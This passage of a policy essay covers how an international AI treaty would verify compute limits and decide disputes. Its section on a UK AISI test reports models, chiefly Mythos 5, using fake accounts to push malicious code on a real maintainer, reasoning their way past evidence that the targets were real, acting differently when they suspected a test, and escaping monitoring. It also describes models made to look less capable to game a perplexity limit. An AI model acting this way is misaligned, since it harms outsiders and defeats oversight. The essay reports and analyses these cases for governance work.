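The history of oil tankers avoids some of these problems because governments changed the method of enforcement while the industry stayed the same. A 1954 treaty limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they routinely released several times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep ballast water apart from oil. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

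Downs and colleagues give much of the credit to detention, while others emphasise how easy the tanks were to check. Both changed at the same time, so this case can't show how much each contributed, but the result supports combining them. Detention also penalised the shipowner who had made the decision, and it didn't require a council vote.

Overall, the evidence is strongest for exclusion from a market. It worked on tankers and on countries that wanted to sell emission permits, and the grey list shows that banks can impose a real cost without a government order. Tariff threats have changed some policies, mostly when the threatening country was a large customer. There is good evidence that technical help works where a government lacks staff or expertise, as with the missing reports under the Montreal Protocol, but it does little when a government is hiding something.

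Suspending a country's vote, as the OPCW did with Syria, has much less behind it.

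## What could prove an AI violation

What counts as proof of a violation depends on the rule. A port inspector could prove one by finding that an oil tanker had no separate ballast tanks, but few AI rules would be that easy to check. The table covers three rules that a treaty might impose on Arland.

| Rule | What would prove a breach | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations | Records that tie particular chips, dates and code to a total above the limit | A high electricity bill |
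| No model that can break into a defended computer network unaided | A repeatable test in which the model does it | A company's warning that its next model might manage it |
| Report every serious incident within 15 days | Evidence of the incident, of when the company learned of it, and of its failure to report | The incident alone |

Testing can prove that a model has a banned capability but can never prove that the capability is absent. Counting chips can sometimes prove that a site stayed within the compute limit. Whether a company violated the reporting duty depends on what its people knew, which neither chip counts nor model tests can show.

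The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

### Counting operations

The size of a training run is

operations = chips × top speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

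Suppose a hall in Arland has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days the hall could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the limit. A hall with 1,000 such chips could not reach the limit in that time even at full speed, so inspectors could rule out a violation there by counting the chips.

Inspectors would need compute accounting for the larger hall, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes. The company lists everything its chips did, inspectors check the list, and the company then shows that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation.

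Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. Suppose inspectors can account for 700,000 of them. The other 200,000 allow 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent efficiency, which is under the limit, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ at full speed, which is over it. The verdict therefore depends on how efficiently the company could have used its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that estimate among the open research problems.

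Confirming the 700,000 is difficult too. Inspectors could rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve.

A company can also gain capability without crossing the limit by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by improving an existing model with a shorter run. Or it could spread a run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though frontier models are much larger. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory, since few companies make them, than search for secret data centres.

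### What works now

| Evidence | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | How much computing a site could do | Usable now, if the state grants access |
| Power records | A large, steady load and its dates | Usable now, but only for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Usable now, but each company sees only its own customers |
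| Signal delays between a chip and known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term, in a software version |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations the chips performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread widely |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the declared run produced the declared model | Still research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything, including what managers knew | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

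Ansari, whose review supplies most of these ratings, concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector with a camera in the hall doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. But governments with something to hide are the least likely to let inspectors in, and Syria resisted inspections for years after 2008.

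Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right. This would be the easiest violation to prove, but proving it would not show what had happened inside the hall.

### How often a flag would be wrong

Suppose a treaty covers 500 data centres, five of which are breaking the limit. A monitoring system flags 90 per cent of violators and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the others. On average it flags

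5 × 0.9 = 4.5 violators

495 × 0.02 = 9.9 innocent sites

The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.9) = 31 per cent

The system sounds accurate, but more than two thirds of its flags are false because innocent sites are so much more common. A flag would justify a visit, not an accusation. Now suppose that a second system has the same error rates and also flags the site:

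(4.5 × 0.9) ÷ (4.5 × 0.9 + 9.9 × 0.02) = 95 per cent

This works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. A power meter and an infrared camera do not, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A weather service running a big simulation could set off both. If half the innocent sites that trip the first system also trip the second, the result falls to

4.05 ÷ (4.05 + 4.95) = 45 per cent

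That falls short of the balance of probabilities. A power record and an employee's account are a much stronger pair of evidence, since a weather simulation would not cause an employee to report a secret training run.

Requiring two flags also lowers the share of violators caught from 90 per cent to 81, so about one of the five would escape.

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate is invented, and nobody has a good real figure. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip data with 95 per cent accuracy, but they have not systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, a single flag would be correct only 15 per cent of the time.

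### Insiders and company logs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one does so is

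1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent

With ten people, it is 18 per cent. This calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, which is doubtful when everyone fears the same employer or police. If AI agents take over more of the work, a secret project will also involve fewer people who could talk.

An insider is most useful when they have documents. Company logs can show who started a run, on which chips and with what data, but a company can rewrite them, as somebody did with the Moscow laboratory's database. One safeguard is to compute a hash of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A company could deposit this hash with an outside body every day without revealing the logs' contents. Ansari describes a related proposal in which chips save snapshots of a model during training and send hashes of them to a server that inspectors trust. A hash can expose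 later changes, but not whether the logs were true when the company wrote them.

### Why capability is harder to measure than plutonium

Unlike the weight of a plutonium sample, a model's test score depends on the tester's skill, tools, time and choice of instructions, so a failed test may reflect poor testing. The developer can also make the model more capable after the test, by training it further or letting it compute for longer on each problem.

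Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. AI also lacks a natural threshold. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium corresponds roughly to one bomb, but nobody has found an equivalent level of hacking skill for AI models.

Inspectors must also make sure they are testing the right model, since a company could hand over a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip, which could confirm that the model is the one the company uses. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

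### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that avoids some of these difficulties: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and a lower figure means better prediction.

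Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction of further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

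Perplexity is a single number that depends little on the tester's ingenuity, and it reflects progress that chip counts do not. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code, and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply arguing that perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

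Loss per token is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. One divides the passage into 120 tokens and scores 0.75, while the other uses 150 and scores 0.60. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. OpenAI researchers answered that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

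Anthropic's objections are harder to answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic warned that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

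The evidence confirms that the second stage matters. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capability of openly available models at a fixed perplexity rises 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open frontier. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put more effort into other methods.

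A company could also game the limit by making a model look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, though Pachocki's post does not say who that would be.

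A loss below the limit would come close to proving a breach, provided the model had not seen the test text in training, because a company can't make a model predict new text better than the model is able to. But a company can easily make a model predict badly, so a loss above the limit would prove very little.

### A British test that reached real people

Perplexity can't show how a model will behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to investigate what models had done in one of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on, as was normal at AISI, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

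On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the team then reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

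AISI had advantages that investigators of chemical attacks lack. It had detailed transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, so nobody disputed which system had acted. It could also rerun the event.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took Mythos 5's summary of its work from shortly before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, it carried on with the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly about the same situation, it mostly said that an attack would harm a real person.

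So ignorance can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", since all its clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They admit that the evidence for the cause is indirect, because they knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model and relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which they could not verify. An investigator would treat an accused person's account with similar caution.

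#### Models that suspect a test

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. However, they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, and to identify such a test when AISI asked them afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified such a test in 45 per cent of cases when asked.

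XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training, which is the safer view until someone separates the two causes.

In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse than it would outside the test, so an accused company could dismiss a bad result on those grounds. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better, which an accuser could use to dismiss a good result.

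#### The maker and the tester

AISI and Anthropic both published their reports on 23 October. They had shared findings while they worked, and both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had said in August that its own design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour".

The experiments suggest that both organisations contributed to the incident. Some models never attacked under the same simulated conditions, so the conditions alone do not explain what Mythos 5 did. But Mythos 5 could not have reached a real maintainer from a closed test system. UK AISI accepts this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous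 capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs.

It would be fair to hold AISI responsible for letting the agents out, and Anthropic for a model that acted despite strong signs that its targets were real. AISI's failing is easier to prove because the open connection was part of the test's design, while proving Anthropic's took weeks of experiments.

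The law on state responsibility would make the difference larger. AISI is part of a government department, so the UK would be directly responsible for AISI's conduct if the incident had broken an international obligation. To hold the United States responsible for Anthropic's part, an accuser would first have to show that the US government controlled Anthropic's conduct or failed to exercise due diligence. This difference could discourage governments from running dangerous tests or from reporting what goes wrong in them.

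AISI would have met the 15-day reporting rule, since it published its first report on 4 August, a week after its staff saw the data leave. The treaty would still have to specify whether the 15 days start when the agent acts or when somebody notices, and whether the tester, the maker or both must report. An agent's conduct can also go unnoticed. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

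AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither investigator was neutral. AISI is therefore giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. This is sensible because the full transcripts contain sensitive information that AISI can't simply publish.

### An accusation of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they had used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Distillation would matter under a compute limit because it can transfer some of a large model's abilities without a large training run.

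Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that other firms had confirmed some of the identifications. It gave totals for each company but did not publish the logs. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on pirated books and had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, which may make Anthropic hypocritical but doesn't rebut its evidence.

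Logs can show that accounts linked to a company asked many questions, but not what the company did with the answers. Companies also question rival models to compare them with their own. Such comparisons could plausibly explain the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but are unlikely to explain the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax.

To prove copying, an investigator would need the accused company's training data, an engineer's testimony or a trace in the finished model. An accuser could plant such a trace by giving suspect accounts a few harmless, made-up answers, then check whether the accused company's model later repeated them. The accuser would have to give a neutral expert the list of answers beforehand, or the accused company could claim that the accuser chose them after seeing the model.

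## How a proposed AI commission would decide a case

Anthropic could publish its accusation of copying, but no international body could examine both sides' records and decide who was right. Researchers have proposed several bodies that might do this. Even the most detailed proposals contain far more about inspections than about how the body would reach a verdict.

### The designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and requires approval for runs above 10²².

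An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Both governments would also run their own verification, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with them.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same articles on disputes. One important difference is that a majority of its council can order an inspection. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Under both texts, a case would go as follows:

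1. A state notifies the accused state, the council and the agency's director-general. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can ask for more information or order a challenge inspection. The accused must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave.
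3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes.

Both drafts leave out things a judge would need. They require "credible" information for an inspection but set no standard of proof for a violation. The accused has five days to reply, but the council has no deadline. Scher and colleagues' articles on the Council and on disputes do not bar a member from voting on its own case, whereas ICAO's rules barred Australia from voting in the MH17 case.

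Other designs cover only part of the process. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model their inspectorate on the OPCW and add routine visits to the largest data centres. They don't discuss votes, findings or penalties.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) focuses on incentives. It proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation of frontier AI, and a ban on advanced chip imports by countries without a certified system.

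Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Someone would still have to rule on a disputed audit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, examines five processes, including auditing, verification and incentives, but not adjudication.

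### Arland and its company

Suppose Brenia accuses its neighbour Arland of an undeclared training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Brenia has power records and an infrared image of a hall with 10,000 chips. Arland replies that a private company acted alone, but refuses to release the company's logs because the hall also does work for its army.

Brenia might not need to prove that the run took place. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Arland's chips are about as fast as H100s, so an undeclared hall would exceed that limit more than 600 times over, and an inspector could prove it by counting the chips. Counting would not be enough, though, if Arland had declared the hall and hidden only the run.

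The defence that the company acted alone should fail under this draft, because each state must prevent such runs and not permit anyone in its jurisdiction to carry them out. But a lawyer could argue that a government can't "permit" something it doesn't know about. A clause like the one in the Outer Space Treaty would rule out that argument.

Such a clause would penalise a government whose own company deceived it, much as RUSADA was penalised for tampering it had not done. That drawback seems acceptable, since proving what ministers knew could take years. The draft also lets an honest government limit the damage, because a state that discovers an illegal run must stop it and report it. South Korea's mild treatment in 2004 suggests that coming forward helps.

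### Ordering the inspection

Whether inspectors go to Arland depends heavily on the design:

- **Scher and colleagues:** the United States and China must both agree, so Arland is safe if either protects it.
- **The annotated draft:** a majority of the council must agree.
- **The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule:** the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 of 41 members, vote to stop it.
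- **Andersson Sundén and colleagues:** an anomaly in the monitoring data is enough, with no accuser and no vote.

No state used the chemical weapons rule against Assad's Syria, but false alarms could overwhelm an automatic trigger. Both drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 per country per year. In the earlier example of 500 data centres, a system with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 29 sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. If the flagged sites were distributed in the same proportion, about 22 would be in the United States, which exceeds the cap.

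An alarm could instead trigger an automatic demand for records, and inspectors would visit only if the records didn't explain the alarm. This would reduce the number of visits, and still no government would have to make an accusation.

Both drafts also require the accused state to approve the inspectors. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would stop Arland from delaying a visit by withholding approval, but Arland could still reject the best experts before any dispute began. Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023.

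### A freeze before the verdict

While the council deliberates, the company could finish its model and copy it elsewhere. Searching cars at the gate wouldn't prevent the copying, because the company could send the model over a network. The commission would therefore want the power to order provisional measures, such as disconnecting the hall from the network and stopping its training runs until inspectors arrive. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets the Technical Body pause a declared run that shows worrying capabilities.

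A freeze would be expensive if Arland were innocent. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $720,000 a day. In the earlier example, accusations based on two overlapping signals, such as power use and heat, were right only 45 per cent of the time, so most freezes based on such evidence would hit innocent companies. A freeze of a few days would be defensible if there were reasonable grounds for it and the company were compensated if the accusation failed. An open-ended freeze would in effect punish the company without a finding that it had broken the rules.

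Provisional measures also depend on someone carrying them out. In sport, federations can enforce a suspension by keeping the athlete out of a race. The ICJ's provisional orders bind states, but Russia ignored the March 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. An order to Arland would work better if the cloud company or chip supplier could carry it out.

### What Arland's refusal proves

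Refusing access would break the 24-hour rule in either draft, and the commission could prove that breach immediately. It is less clear whether the refusal is also evidence of the training run. The Strasbourg court has been more willing than the ICJ to treat a refusal as evidence.

The answer depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Start with the 45 per cent probability from the power records and the infrared image. Suppose 80 per cent of guilty states would refuse access, and 30 per cent of innocent ones would too, to protect military secrets. The probability that Arland is guilty becomes

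(0.45 × 0.8) ÷ (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3) = 69 per cent

Now suppose the commission first offers a protected inspection. Arland may cover its military equipment, and inspectors from a neutral country see only the records they need to add up the chips' work. If only 5 per cent of innocent states would still refuse, the same refusal gives

(0.45 × 0.8) ÷ (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.05) = 93 per cent

So the commission should make a reasonable offer before it draws any conclusion from a refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement called managed access. Some innocent governments would refuse even a good offer, particularly if they expected an attack, as Iran does, so the commission should use a refusal only to support other evidence. Brenia would do well to find an engineer who had worked on the run.

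### Who investigates, who votes and who pays

Scher and colleagues' proposal barely separates the investigators from the voters, because the same two governments would gather intelligence, receive the inspectors' reports and decide the case. Scher and colleagues expect that neither government would trust a verdict unless it rested on that government's own analysis.

That is probably true, and it fits past practice between two powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases under bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47 per cent. But this agreement is meant to cover the whole world, and Arland's accuser could also be its judge.

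The OPCW's division of labour would protect Arland better, but it is slow. The report on Kafr Zeita came out more than nine years after the attack. The voters can also still ignore a sound report. Setting a deadline for each stage would deal with the delay better than merging the two jobs.

The commission would also need to choose a standard of proof before its first case. If it chose one afterwards, the loser would say it had picked the standard to fit the result, and Russia is already challenging the standard used in the MH17 case. The argument against choosing early is that nobody yet knows how good AI evidence will be, so a high standard might make every case impossible to prove.

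Linking the standard of proof to the consequence resolves most of this. Reasonable grounds could justify an inspection or a short freeze, and comfortable satisfaction could justify cutting off chips. The evidence against Brenia might meet the second standard if it included a refusal and an engineer's account, but the infrared image and the power records alone would not.

None of this helps if one member can disable the commission. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council appoints the director-general and adopts the budget, and its members fund the commission. Either government could withhold its funding or leave the director-general's post vacant, as the United States did with judges' seats at the WTO.

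As a remedy, the ICJ's rules suggest electing officials by majority and keeping them in office until their successors arrive. The old budget could continue until members agree on a new one. Governments would object that control over appointments and money is their only check on a body that exceeds its powers. Allowing a large majority to dismiss an official would preserve that check without giving it to any single state.

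The commission would also need a generous budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

### The vote

Suppose the investigators conclude that the company carried out the run and that Arland is responsible. A council of 41 states, the same size as the OPCW's, then votes on whether to adopt the finding. The table shows two possible votes.

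| Rule | 30 for, 4 against, 7 abstaining | 24 for, 5 against, 12 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |
| Two thirds of all members (28 votes) | Passes | Fails |
| Two thirds of members voting | Passes | Passes |
| Reverse consensus | Passes | Passes |

Under consensus, a single friendly council member could block a finding against Arland. The rule has some merit, because states join more readily when nobody can outvote them, and a finding that no member opposes is hard to dismiss. But any state with a powerful ally would be practically immune from an adverse finding.

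The 28-vote rule is harder to meet than it looks. The same share of all members, two thirds, would be 24 votes on the IAEA's Board, so the Board's findings against Iran (22 and 19 votes) and Syria (17) would have failed. Some governments might have voted differently, though, if abstaining had had the same effect as voting against.

Under reverse consensus, a finding stands unless every member votes to reject it. Brenia could therefore uphold the finding with its vote alone, so in practice the investigators would decide the case. This makes it hard for members to reject a correct finding for political reasons, but equally hard to reject a mistaken one, so Arland would need a right of appeal to judges whom no single member could remove. Members would then fight over the choice of investigators and judges, as they did at the WTO.

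Neither form of consensus works on a council of two. If the United States accused China, China could block the finding under ordinary consensus, while the United States could get it adopted alone under reverse consensus.

For a larger council, the best compromise is probably to require a quorum and a two-thirds majority of those voting, and to bar the accused state from voting. This prevents a few allies from blocking a finding, and governments that don't want to take sides can abstain without helping the accused.

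### Making the finding count

Cutting off Arland's chip imports would be the most promising penalty, since past cases involving tankers and emission permits favour excluding violators from a market. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, so a few governments could enforce the ban.

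But it would not affect the 10,000 chips already in the hall, and smuggling would weaken it. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. The commission could also make the company surrender its hardware, but only with Arland's help. A ban on the company, enforced by cloud providers and chip sellers in other countries, would reach the people who ordered the run, as detaining ships in port reached shipowners.

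Arland might leave the treaty, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. The annotated draft discourages this by requiring a state to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The drafters say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also concede that North Korea left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

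### Would great powers accept a judge?

The example so far has assumed that Arland is a small country. The United States and China together have roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance, according to an estimate that Gomes cites, and neither signed the September 2026 statement on frontier AI. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. They suggest starting with transparency measures.

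Others think a deal is possible sooner. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is less optimistic, and argues that China will not accept permanent second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

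Much of this disagreement is about how valuable it would be to win the race. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. If racing alone is worth 2, restraint is the better choice when

3p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 50 per cent

In that case, good inspections might be enough, because they raise each side's confidence in the other. If racing alone is worth 4, the condition becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true. Inspections then can't produce a deal by themselves, and Salib's kind of pressure becomes necessary. Nobody knows which numbers better match the two governments' views, which could change with the technology.

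The United States and China are at least talking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes new government talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was also on the agenda for Xi Jinping's September visit to the White House. Chinese and Western researchers have since worked together on the technical side. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

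During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections but not a judge who could rule against them, which suggests how far states might go in accepting an AI commission. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

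A commission might have to begin the same way, by establishing facts about the United States and China and leaving the verdict to governments. If it could issue binding findings only against smaller states, those states would resent the inequality, as many resent the NPT's.

### Could any procedure be fast enough?

Arland's hall performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency. It would cross Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ in

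10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

An illegal run could therefore start and finish before Arland's five days to reply ended. The draft would mainly prevent this by having runs checked beforehand. Inspectors would have continuing access to large clusters and would approve each substantial run in person. The director-general could also tighten a threshold immediately for 30 days without waiting for the Council. These rules are sensible, and a freeze would help further, because the procedure then wouldn't have to finish before the run did.

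Better training methods are a more serious threat. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The draft therefore bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it. The treaty might gain only a few years unless the ban held.

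### Acting without a verdict

Brenia could also skip the commission. Under both drafts, any party with credible evidence may take Protective Actions as a last resort, and in an emergency it need not try sanctions first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

Both drafts also presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Brenia could therefore claim the right to bomb the hall even if Arland's company had been training a model for drug research. But the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and many lawyers doubt that its right of self-defence covers a strike on a threat that is not imminent.

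The drafters reply that governments will attack if they feel threatened enough, whatever a treaty contains. They argue that written conditions make abuse less likely and deter states from building superintelligence, and they hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents. Those strikes left inspectors unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, and an attack on Arland might similarly destroy the logs and leave nobody sure whether a copy of the model had survived.

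The council is supposed to review each action afterwards. Scher and colleagues' rule requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The annotated draft is a little better, because its council must also report to a conference of all the parties. An independent panel should do the review, and a state should have to bring its evidence to an emergency session before it strikes. A government that can wait 24 hours for access to a site could usually wait that long for a vote, though it might not if it believed it faced extinction.
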